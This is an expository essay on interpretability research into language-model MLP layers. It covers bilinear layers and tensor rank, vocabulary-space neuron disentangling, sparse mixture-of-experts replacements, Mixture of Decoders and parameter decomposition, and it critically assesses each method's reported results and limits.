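Pearce and colleagues looked at how the layer computes the first of these output features. Its strongest interactions pair an input feature for negation with one that favours negative words. Neither kind interacts much with itself, so the output feature needs both. If the story so far suggests that the next word is "bad", adding "not" switches the prediction to "good".

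The interaction matrix has two eigenvalues that stand out from the rest, 0.62 and −0.66. Calling their eigenvectors $q$ and $p$, we can apply the pairing identity from the theorem on quadratic functions:

$$0.62\,(q\cdot x)^2 - 0.66\,(p\cdot x)^2 \approx (0.79\,q\cdot x + 0.81\,p\cdot x)(0.79\,q\cdot x - 0.81\,p\cdot x).$$

One untied neuron could therefore compute this part of the circuit, which would take two tied neurons. The untied neuron's two input directions would be almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.03. This is consistent with the neuron multiplying a signal for whether there is a negation by a signal for which sentiment is expected. It is also consistent with the geometry that Pearce and colleagues found, in which a sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally and the two contributions cancel.

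The paper doesn't report how many of the layer's 2,048 neurons contribute to the circuit, so the number could be one or hundreds. It also describes the example as cherry-picked. Even in this example, the two-eigenvector approximation had a correlation of only 0.66 with the feature's true activation, rising to 0.76 for large activations. With a correlation of 0.66, the approximation accounts for about 44 per cent of the variance after the best possible rescaling.

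### How well a few eigenvectors predict a feature

To see whether this circuit was typical, Pearce and colleagues repeated the approximation for all the features of one layer in each model, about two thirds of the way through. They measured correlation only on inputs where the feature was active. With one eigenvector, the average correlation was about 0.65, and it rose steadily as they added more eigenvectors. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75.

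Pearce and colleagues show the full distribution of correlations as a histogram, but they don't give the share of features with a poor approximation, beyond saying that most had a correlation above 0.75. They report that low correlations generally occurred only for features with weak activations. A correlation of 0.75 is a fairly loose standard, since it leaves about 44 per cent of the variance unexplained.

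Leaving out inactive inputs also makes the test easier. With 30 active features out of 2,048, the average feature is active on about 1.5 per cent of tokens. Pearce and colleagues report generally lower correlations for inactive features and attribute this to noise. The published correlations therefore show how well a few eigenvectors predict the strength of an active feature, but not how well they predict when a feature is active.

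The result also depends heavily on the autoencoder. For the largest model, Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders with larger dictionaries (16 features per dimension) on the output of the same MLP layer, each for twice as long as the one before.

| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Mean correlation, two eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
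| 8 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

The mean correlation more than tripled across the five rows, even though the MLP layer was identical and the autoencoders reconstructed its output almost equally well. Low rank therefore depends on which output directions we measure as well as on the layer. I suspect that training the autoencoders for longer moves their features towards directions that the layer computes simply, but the experiment doesn't test this.

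Low rank for each feature also doesn't mean that the layer could be narrower. Giving each of the smallest model's 2,048 features its own neurons would take one or two untied neurons per feature, depending on the signs of the eigenvalues, or between 2,048 and 4,096 in total. The layer has 2,048. Sharing neurons between features might reduce the number needed, but nobody has tested by how much.

### What a bilinear layer costs

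These findings would matter more if developers could replace the layers in current models with bilinear ones without making the models perform much worse. In Shazeer's 2020 experiments, bilinear layers did better than ReLU layers and slightly worse than SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues compared three gated layers in a six-layer TinyStories model with roughly 30 million parameters. The table gives the final loss, where lower is better.

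| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

When trained on the same data, the SwiGLU model has a loss 0.016 lower than the bilinear model, so it gives the correct next token about 1.6 per cent more probability on average. SwiGLU needed 6 per cent fewer passes through the data to match the bilinear model's final loss. With the same training time the difference nearly disappears, though Pearce and colleagues note that more efficient code could change this. They found similar results at every size they tried, but all of these models are tiny by current standards, and a gap that is negligible at this scale could grow or shrink in a model thousands of times larger.

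Another option is to convert a model that already exists. The gate function in SwiGLU belongs to a family,

$$g_\beta(z) = z\,\sigma(\beta z),$$

where $\beta = 1$ gives the usual SwiGLU gate. At $\beta = 0$ the sigmoid is always $\tfrac12$, so the gate is just $z/2$ and the layer is bilinear. Lowering $\beta$ gradually lets the rest of the network adapt.

Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama-1.1B, which had been trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. For comparison, they trained a second copy the same way with $\beta$ fixed at 1. The bilinear version's loss was about 0.05 higher than the copy's, which corresponds to about 5 per cent less probability for the correct token, and the gap was still shrinking when training stopped. They used a single graphics processor and tried only one schedule. The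 conversion used about 0.013 per cent as many tokens as the original training, so a longer attempt might well do better.

A successful conversion would give an existing model exact weight tensors, but those tensors would describe the converted model rather than the original. Fine-tuning changes the weights and could change how the computation is divided among the neurons, even if the loss stays almost the same. Pearce and colleagues didn't report decompositions of the converted layers or compare the neurons in those layers with the original ones.

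### Why a SwiGLU layer has no single tensor

We can't write a trained SwiGLU layer as one finite tensor without converting it first, because the layer isn't a polynomial. Its gate function approaches zero as its input becomes very negative, while any non-constant polynomial grows without limit in magnitude.

Arefin and colleagues instead use a separate tensor for each degree, but the Taylor expansion of $z\,\sigma(z)$ around zero converges only when $|z| < \pi$. At $z=4$ the true value is 3.93, but the partial sums go from 6 to 0.67, 9.2 and then −4.6, and the swings keep growing. The tensors determine the function in principle, but we can't add up their contributions to get the layer's output when a neuron's gate receives a 4.

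We could instead expand around a typical input, or fit the best quadratic for a given input distribution, as Belrose and Rigg did for ordinary MLPs. Both give a usable tensor, but it depends on the inputs we choose. This loses the main advantage of a bilinear layer, whose tensor is the same for all inputs.

### Several concepts in one neuron

Another approach is to study the weights of standard models one neuron at a time. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) looks for separate concepts within a single weight vector of a neuron, without running the model on any text.

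The ROTATE method relies on the model's unembedding matrix $U$, which turns an internal vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a neuron's output direction by $U$ shows which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. If a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest have scores near the average, the vector probably represents something specific. This pattern can be measured by kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has rare, extreme values. Neurons that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept give the idea some support. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95 per cent in OLMo-7B.

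Most neurons have lower kurtosis, perhaps because they combine several concepts. For a weight vector $w$, ROTATE therefore searches for a vector $v$ of the same length that minimises

$$-\lambda \log\!\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(vU)\big) + 1 - \cos(v,w),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between finding high kurtosis and staying close to $w$. Avrahamy and colleagues call the result a vocabulary channel. The method then masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector.

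The channels were tested on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two in Gemma-2-2B-it. For each channel of a neuron's gate direction, a language model wrote a description, then 40 texts that matched it and 40 that didn't. The channel passed if the neuron responded significantly more to the matching texts. Depending on the layer, 46 to 71 per cent of channels passed, compared with 33 to 49 per cent for features from sparse autoencoders and 17 to 25 per cent for a random baseline.

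In a second test, a language model was given a text that strongly activated the neuron and picked the matching channel's description from five options. It was right 49 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. So the channels explain a good part of what these neurons respond to, but far from all of it.

Avrahamy and colleagues also removed one channel at a time from the weights. Removing the channel that best matched an input pushed the neuron's activation towards zero, while removing a different channel left it nearly unchanged. Part of this difference comes from the test's design, because they matched each input to its most closely aligned channel. The small effect of removing other channels is better evidence that the concepts are separate. Four runs from different random starts found largely the same channels, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.9.

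None of these results show how many concepts each neuron has. Avrahamy and colleagues deliberately didn't estimate that number. They fixed the number of searches at 50 because that reconstructed the weight vectors well. The method favours concepts that correspond to particular tokens, and it worked best in middle and late layers.

### Rank one does not mean one concept

A bilinear neuron contributes one rank-one term, $w \otimes u \otimes v$, whatever its vectors contain. If each of the three vectors is a sum of 50 channels, expanding the outer product gives $50^3 = 125{,}000$ combinations of two input concepts and an output concept, but the term still has rank one.

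Rank one does restrict how the concepts combine. A neuron passes on a single number, so it can't choose one of its output concepts for one input and a different one for another. Avrahamy and colleagues note that all the output channels contribute whenever the neuron fires. To produce concept $A$ from $a$ and concept $B$ from $b$, a layer needs at least two neurons, but each of them can still mix the concepts. If both mechanisms also depend on a context direction $c$, then

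$$(c\cdot x)\big[(a\cdot x)A + (b\cdot x)B\big] = \tfrac12 (c\cdot x)\big[((a+b)\cdot x)(A+B) + ((a-b)\cdot x)(A-B)\big].$$

The left side uses two neurons with one concept each, and the right side uses two neurons that each contain both concepts. Both sides have rank two.

The neuron is thus the natural unit for counting width, because the architecture makes each neuron rank one. That is a poor reason to treat it as a unit of meaning. *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (2026) shows how arbitrary the restriction is. It derives a gated neuron by starting with a unit that applies a full matrix to its input and replacing the matrix with a rank-one approximation. Allowing $R$ rank-one terms inside each unit would be just as easy to define. (In a bilinear layer, such a unit would equal $R$ ordinary neurons with the same output direction.)

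Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, faced a similar problem with matrices. They took a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and ungated MLPs, and split each of 24 weight matrices into a sum of rank-one matrices. A part of an MLP's input matrix reads one direction and can feed many of the layer's 3,072 neurons, so these parts are not the same as neurons. They trained the decomposition to favour parts that the model could do without on most inputs. About 10,000 parts remained in use across the model, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token.

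Some of the rank-one parts still seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along the part's input direction or against it. Several circuits that share a source or a target can also add up to a single rank-one matrix, just as two bilinear neurons with the same $u$ and $w$ can merge into one. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a penalty on parts that the model needs often, to encourage training to split them further. The penalty depends on data because rank doesn't distinguish a part with one job from a part with two.

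The decomposition is still approximate. When the model ran with only the parts identified as necessary for each token, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training compute.

### The missing rank measurement

Little of this evidence concerns tensors, and hardly any concerns tensor rank. In their August 2026 survey, Tarasov and colleagues divide tensor methods for language models into seven areas and consider interpretability the least developed except for tokenisation. They count three substantive works on interpretability: Pearce and colleagues' study of bilinear layers; PolySAE, which adds quadratic and cubic terms to a sparse autoencoder; and TensorLens, which writes a whole transformer as a tensor that changes with the input. Only the first decomposes the fixed weights of an MLP layer.

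The survey also mentions TRAWL, a compression method that does apply CP decomposition to a language model's weights. It stacks several weight matrices into a three-way array indexed by row, column and matrix. The number of terms therefore reflects how much the matrices share patterns, and doesn't directly measure how many neurons a layer needs.

Attention uses a matrix to score pairs of positions in a text. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) examines these matrices in fourteen language models and finds that they generally have large effective rank. MLP interaction matrices may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that trained weights are low-rank.

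A search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no measurement of CP rank or atom rank for an MLP layer in a trained language model. The measurement looks feasible for the smallest model that Pearce and colleagues trained. Its layers very likely have an exact atom rank of 2,048, for the same reason that random layers do, so the useful result would be the error of the best fit with 1,500, 1,000 or 500 neurons. Comparing the original neurons with one another takes about 4 million inner products between effective atoms, which a computer can easily do. The fits could get stuck, as they did with much smaller targets, so each error would only be an upper limit on the best possible one, but it would still show that a given number of neurons is enough for a given accuracy. The same test could be run on the converted layers of TinyLlama, which originally used SwiGLU.

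## How few neurons suffice for one input

Weights alone can't show how many neurons matter on a given input, because that also depends on which inputs the layer receives. Even when a layer uses all its neurons on every input, a replacement layer may need only a few of its own neurons for each input.

Take a layer that passes four numbers on unchanged, so $y = x$. (An untied bilinear layer with biases can do this.) It needs four neurons, one for each dimension that its outputs span. Suppose its neurons read and write along these four perpendicular directions:

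$$h_1 = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad h_2 = \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad h_3 = \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad h_4 = \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

On the input $(3,0,0,0)$, each of the four neurons computes $1.5$ and adds $1.5\,h_a$ to the output. These contributions sum to $(3,0,0,0)$, and removing any one of them leaves a squared error equal to a quarter of the output's squared size.

Now suppose that every input in the data has only one nonzero entry. A replacement layer could have one neuron for each entry and activate only the neuron for the nonzero entry. The function needs four neurons, and on each input the original layer uses four but the replacement uses one. A small number of active neurons in a replacement therefore doesn't mean that few of the original neurons were active.

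The replacement's total number of neurons also has to be limited. The output for any single input is one vector, so a layer with a separate neuron for every possible input would need only one neuron at a time.

### The secret-mixtures hypothesis

Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, proposes that sparse replacements exist for the MLP layers of ordinary language models. The replacements are mixtures of experts. Such a layer contains $m$ small MLPs, called experts, and a router that decides which of them to use:

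$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i(x)\, f_i(x).$$

The router usually multiplies $x$ by a matrix to get one score per expert, keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the other coefficients $g_i(x)$ to zero. If each expert has $e$ neurons, $ke$ neurons are active on each input.

The hypothesis is that a mixture of experts with few active neurons can closely approximate the dense layers of a language model, with the error averaged over the inputs these layers receive when the model processes text. It does not concern the many recent models that have mixture-of-experts layers by design.

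The hypothesis would fail for Gaussian inputs. Boix-Adsera proves that if the $d$ inputs are independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance, a mixture with fewer than $d/2$ active neurons can't closely approximate even $y = x$, unless the number of possible combinations of experts grows exponentially with $d$. (The theorem covers routers that give all active experts equal weight.)

The proof divides the inputs into regions, one for each combination of active experts. Within a region, the output depends on $x$ only through one weighted sum per active neuron. If fewer than $d/2$ neurons are active, more than half the directions of $x$ don't affect the output. The approximation can still be good if the inputs in the region hardly vary along those directions, but such thin regions have very little probability under a Gaussian distribution. When $d = 1{,}024$, for example, a fixed set of 128 neurons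 can recover at most 12.5 per cent of the variance, and choosing among a moderate number of sets raises this only slightly.

Activations in language models have more structure, since a few sparse-autoencoder features can approximate each one. Suppose that every input is an exact combination of $k$ features, each a unit vector $v_i$, and that the features are nearly perpendicular. Then for any linear function $Ax$,

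$$Ax \approx \sum_{i\ \text{active}} (v_i\cdot x)\,Av_i ,$$

so a mixture with one neuron per feature needs only $k$ active neurons. The replacement for the four-number layer is the simplest case, with perpendicular features and $k=1$.

For fixed $k$, Boix-Adsera expects the error to shrink like $1/\sqrt d$, the typical cosine similarity between two random directions. For $k$ random directions, the worst-case relative error is roughly $2\sqrt{k/d} + k/d$, which is 0.56 for 32 features in 512 dimensions. The theorem makes sparse replacements plausible but doesn't guarantee accurate ones at these sizes.

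### Where tensor rank enters the argument

An MLP layer isn't linear, so Boix-Adsera extends the theorem to polynomials whose terms all have degree $p$. Such a polynomial has a tensor $B$ with one output slot and $p$ input slots. A lemma shows that if $B$ has CP rank $r$, a network of at most $C_p\,r$ tied neurons with activation function $t^p$ computes the polynomial, where $C_p$ depends only on $p$.

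To see why, take one rank-one term, $w\otimes u_1\otimes\dots\otimes u_p$. It multiplies the $p$ weighted sums $u_1\cdot x, \dots, u_p\cdot x$ and writes the product along $w$. As with the monomials earlier, $2^{p-1}$ tied neurons can compute this product. At degree three, for instance,

$$abc = \tfrac1{24}\big[(a+b+c)^3 - (a+b-c)^3 - (a-b+c)^3 + (a-b-c)^3\big],$$

which takes four, and in general one can take $C_p = 2^{p-1}$. (Boix-Adsera's proof uses polynomial interpolation and leaves the constant unspecified.) A cubic whose tensor has rank 7 therefore needs at most 28 tied neurons.

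The extended theorem uses the rank of a smaller tensor $B_i$ for each feature $v_i$, rather than the rank of the whole tensor. Filling one of the input slots with $v_i$ gives $B_i$, which describes how this feature combines with the rest of the input. Feature $i$ gets an expert that computes these combinations. If every $B_i$ has rank at most $r$, each expert needs at most $C_p\,r$ neurons, so at most $k\,C_p\,r$ neurons are active at once.

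For a bilinear layer, $B_i$ is a matrix. If it has rank $r$, then $r$ untied neurons are enough for the expert, and all of them can use $v_i$ as one of their input directions:

$$f_i(x) = \sum_{s=1}^{r} w_s\,(u_s\cdot x)(v_i\cdot x).$$

Boix-Adsera estimates that, for a generic polynomial and a fixed number of active features, a dense layer needs on the order of $d$ times as many active neurons as a mixture. The estimate uses ranks of $d^{p+1}$ for the full tensor and $d^p$ for each $B_i$. Both are too large by a factor of $d$, but the errors cancel in the ratio. At $p=1$, for example, the full tensor is a $d\times d$ matrix, so its rank is at most $d$, not $d^2$.

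Actual layers have far fewer neurons than generic polynomials require, so the construction may not save any. In the earlier bilinear layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 neurons, each $B_i$ has rank 512 if the weights are random. Ten active features would then use 5,120 neurons, over twice as many as the layer has. With ten active features, the construction saves neurons only if the matrices have rank of about 200 or less.

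An expert for every pair of features would take fewer neurons per input, since ten features form only 55 pairs and each pair needs one neuron. But a dictionary of 2,048 features would need about 2.1 million experts.

Boix-Adsera didn't measure the rank of feature interactions in any trained layer. The experiments test the hypothesis that tensor rank helped to motivate, but not whether low rank is why it holds.

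### Sparse students for three language models

To test the hypothesis, Boix-Adsera distilled a middle MLP layer from each of three language models: Pythia-70M, Gemma-3-270M and Pythia-410M. Running Wikipedia text through the earlier layers gave about 4 million training inputs and 200,000 test inputs for each layer.

Some students were ordinary MLPs with reduced width. The others were mixtures of 10,000 or 100,000 experts with one neuron each. Each mixture also had a shared expert, a small MLP that was always on and had as many neurons as the router selected for each input. A mixture with 256 active neurons thus had 128 in the shared expert and 128 that the router selected.

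As a control, Boix-Adsera trained the same kinds of students on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance as the real ones.

On real activations, the mixtures reproduced the layers better than dense students with the same number of active neurons. For Gemma-3-270M and Pythia-410M, a mixture sometimes did as well as a dense student with eight times as many active neurons. On Gaussian inputs, the mixtures had no significant advantage.

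Boix-Adsera plots most of the errors as curves but gives exact values for mixtures with 256 active neurons that imitate a layer of Pythia-70M. The mixture split evenly between shared and selected neurons left 2.28 per cent of the variance in the layer's outputs unexplained, compared with 2.5 per cent for 64 shared and 192 selected neurons and 2.97 per cent for no shared expert. The original layer has 2,048 neurons, so the best of these mixtures accounted for nearly 98 per cent of the variance with an eighth as many active neurons.

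I find the Gaussian control the most informative part of the paper. The original layer has the same weights in both conditions, so it computes the same function, and no measure of that function's rank could explain the difference. The difference must come from the inputs, but not from their mean or covariance. This rules out the simple explanation that real activations lie near a low-dimensional subspace.

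The control doesn't show which remaining property of the inputs matters. It could be sparsity in a dictionary, as the theorem assumes, but tight clustering might also favour mixtures. A comparison of the trained experts with dictionary features would help settle this, but Boix-Adsera doesn't report one.

Activating few neurons also doesn't guarantee little computation, because the router has to score every expert. For the Pythia-70M students, Boix-Adsera simplified the router by factoring its matrix through 128 dimensions. Scoring 100,000 experts still takes about 12.9 million multiplications per input, compared with about 2.1 million for the whole original layer. Scoring 10,000 experts takes about 1.3 million.

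The simplified router usually gave lower errors on real activations than an unrestricted one, although the unrestricted router can represent everything the simplified one can. So both the optimiser and the width limit how well these students do. The mixtures' errors also varied more with the learning rate than the dense students' did. A better training method might therefore reach the same accuracy with fewer active neurons.

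### Mixture of Decoders

In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) argue that limiting the number of active neurons is too restrictive. They mainly compare their method, the Mixture of Decoders (MxD), with transcoders. A transcoder is an MLP that imitates an existing layer using many more neurons, but only the $K$ most active ones are switched on, so its output is always a combination of just $K$ output directions. An MxD leaves all its hidden neurons on and chooses among thousands of matrices that turn their values into an output.

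Let $z$ be the values of $H$ hidden neurons, where $H$ is the width of the original layer. An MxD computes

$$y = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n\, W_n^\top z ,$$

where at most $K$ of the coefficients $a_n$ are nonzero. Each expert is now a matrix $W_n$ with $H$ rows and one column per output. The version for GPT-2 has 21,490 experts, 3,072 hidden neurons and 768 outputs, so storing every matrix separately would take about 50.7 billion numbers.

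The experts therefore share one matrix $D$, and each expert multiplies the columns of $D$ by its own set of numbers:

$$(W_n)_{ho} = d_{ho}\,c_{no} .$$

This takes only 18.9 million numbers. For example, if

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad c_n = (1, 10),\quad\text{then}\quad W_n = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 20 \\ 3 & 40\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying a column by a nonzero number doesn't change a matrix's rank, so every expert has the same rank as $D$. In trained MxDs with $K=32$, the experts' matrices averaged 99 per cent of the maximum possible rank.

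Although each matrix has full rank, the three-way array that contains them all has a low CP rank. It is the sum

$$\sum_{o} c_{:o}\otimes d_{:o}\otimes e_o ,$$

where $c_{:o}$ and $d_{:o}$ hold the entries for output $o$ and $e_o$ has a 1 in position $o$ and zeros elsewhere. That is one term per output, or 768 for GPT-2. By counting parameters, almost every array of this shape has a CP rank of at least 2 million.

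Oldfield and colleagues also tried an ordinary CP decomposition with $R$ terms, which limits the rank of every expert to $R$. It worked well when $R$ was close to the number of outputs, but next-token loss rose noticeably when $R$ was smaller. These low-rank experts still did far better than transcoders.

A gated neuron also acts as an expert, with the gate value as its coefficient and $w_a v_a^\top$ as its rank-one matrix. A SwiGLU layer is therefore a mixture of rank-one experts, though its architecture doesn't force most of the gates to be near zero.

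Oldfield and colleagues trained 108 replacement layers for GPT-2, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-3B, apparently 36 each of MxDs, transcoders, and transcoders with an added linear path from input to output. They trained each layer on 480 million tokens of web text, then substituted it for the original layer and measured the language model's loss.

The MxDs gave a lower loss at every $K$, and their loss changed little with $K$. At the smallest $K$, their reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller than that of transcoders with the same number of parameters. Single MxD experts also detected topics, languages and other properties of a text about as well as single transcoder neurons. On ten tasks that required information about one person's name, they did slightly worse on average.

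$K$ counts experts, not neurons, so these results don't show that a few neurons are enough for one input. The GPT-2 version computes all 3,072 hidden neurons for every token, even when only one expert is on.

There is also a less interesting explanation for the low error. Because the experts share $D$, the layer's formula simplifies to

$$y = \Big(\sum_n a_n c_n\Big) * \big(D^\top z\big),$$

where $*$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. This is an ordinary MLP whose outputs are rescaled by numbers that depend on the input. If one expert is always on with a coefficient of 1 (which a bias in the router would allow) and its scaling numbers all equal 1, the MxD can copy the original layer exactly at any $K$.

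Oldfield and colleagues found that their MxDs learned to send every token through one shared expert. Varying $K$ at random during training largely prevented this, with little effect on the error. But even without a shared expert, every output passes through the same dense hidden layer and matrix $D$.

### Splitting the original weights

Bushnaq and colleagues used parameter decomposition to split a language model's weights into the rank-one parts described in the last section. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced an earlier version of their method. A weight matrix can have more parts than its rank, so the parts need not be perpendicular.

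For each input, small trained networks give every part a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each part by a random number between $g$ and 1, so a part can shrink by any amount if $g=0$ but not at all if $g=1$. The model's output must stay the same under this scaling. A penalty on $g$ favors marking as few parts as possible as important.

The method uses random amounts to catch parts that cancel each other out. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, which would make them look unimportant, but removing only one changes the output by 5. The method therefore has to count both as important.

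Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested this on toy networks with known mechanisms and recovered them. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) used a related method to split a toy network into ten rank-one subnetworks, with a reconstruction loss of 6.4 per cent. Each subnetwork corresponded strongly to one input feature.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained the language model's decomposition on both random removals and removals chosen to do as much damage as possible. The model needed an average of 205 parts per token, counting both attention and MLP weights, with 19 in the second layer and 92 in the fourth. These parts aren't neurons, so the counts can't be converted into numbers of active neurons.

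When used to replace all four MLP layers, the decomposition raised the model's loss less than transcoders did at the same sparsity. This comparison favoured the decomposition, because it was trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to imitate individual layers. When both had the same training objective, the decomposition no longer had a clear advantage, though it still performed better when the test differed from the training.

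### Does a sparse substitute compute in the same way?

A substitute can have a low error without following the original computation. In the four-number layer, for example, the replacement with one active neuron makes no errors if the data contains only inputs with one nonzero entry. But on the input $(1,1,0,0)$, the original returns both ones and the replacement returns only one. Even on the data, no original neuron computes the same thing as a replacement neuron.

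Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which each training input gets its own invented part of the weights. That part produces the right output for the input and is marked as important only there. One more part, never marked as important, makes the sum equal the original weights. Each input needs only one part and the error is zero, but the result is a lookup table. They conclude that a low error is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful decomposition.

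Boix-Adsera's students had at most 100,000 experts for 4 million training inputs and were accurate on new text, so they can't be simple lookup tables. They could still use a different method from the original layer that happens to work on similar text. Boix-Adsera presents distillation as a test of whether a structure is sufficient to reproduce a layer's behaviour, and notes that students can be much larger when they don't have to reuse the original weights. That is a fair defence of the hypothesis as stated, which only concerns approximation. But the paper also claims that MLP layers "secretly implement" sparse mixtures, and supporting that claim would require evidence about the original neurons.

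Oldfield and colleagues are more cautious and call accurate reconstruction "some evidence" of faithfulness. Chrysos (2026), in *Beyond Neuron-Level Sparsity*, a short summary by one of the paper's authors, likewise treats preserved performance as crucial for faithfulness. Oldfield and colleagues also compared the text that models generated with and without replacement layers, using 512 short prompts and generating 32 tokens after each. The text matched the original model's far more often with an MxD than with a transcoder.

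In another test, they strengthened one expert at a time and asked two language models to judge whether the resulting texts shared a theme. The MxD experts did about as well as transcoder neurons. Both tests examine only the replacement, so an expert can have a clear effect on the text even if the original layer never separates that effect from others.

For bilinear layers, tensor similarity could check whether a replacement computes the same function on all inputs. It doesn't apply to these replacements, because a router that switches experts on and off isn't a polynomial.

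Parameter decomposition addresses the objection best. Its parts sum to the original weights, and the unimportant ones must be removable in any combination. A lookup table generally fails this test, because the parts created for other inputs interfere when only some of them are removed.

However, the trained decomposition only partly passes. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to remove parts that the method had marked as unimportant, and measured how much this changed the model's predictions.

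| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A KL divergence of 0.83 means that the altered model typically assigns about 44 per cent of the original probability to the tokens the original model would produce. At 160 steps, the altered model's predictions are almost unrelated to the original ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues think a decomposition could be much more robust than this, but they don't want complete robustness. A long enough search can combine slight interference from many unused parts into a large change, and a method that had to prevent this might reject decompositions that are useful in practice. They suggest requiring robustness only to the removals that researchers would realistically make, but say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. The figure of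 205 parts per token depends on that choice, because under a stricter test the method would have to mark more parts as important or find a better way to split the weights.
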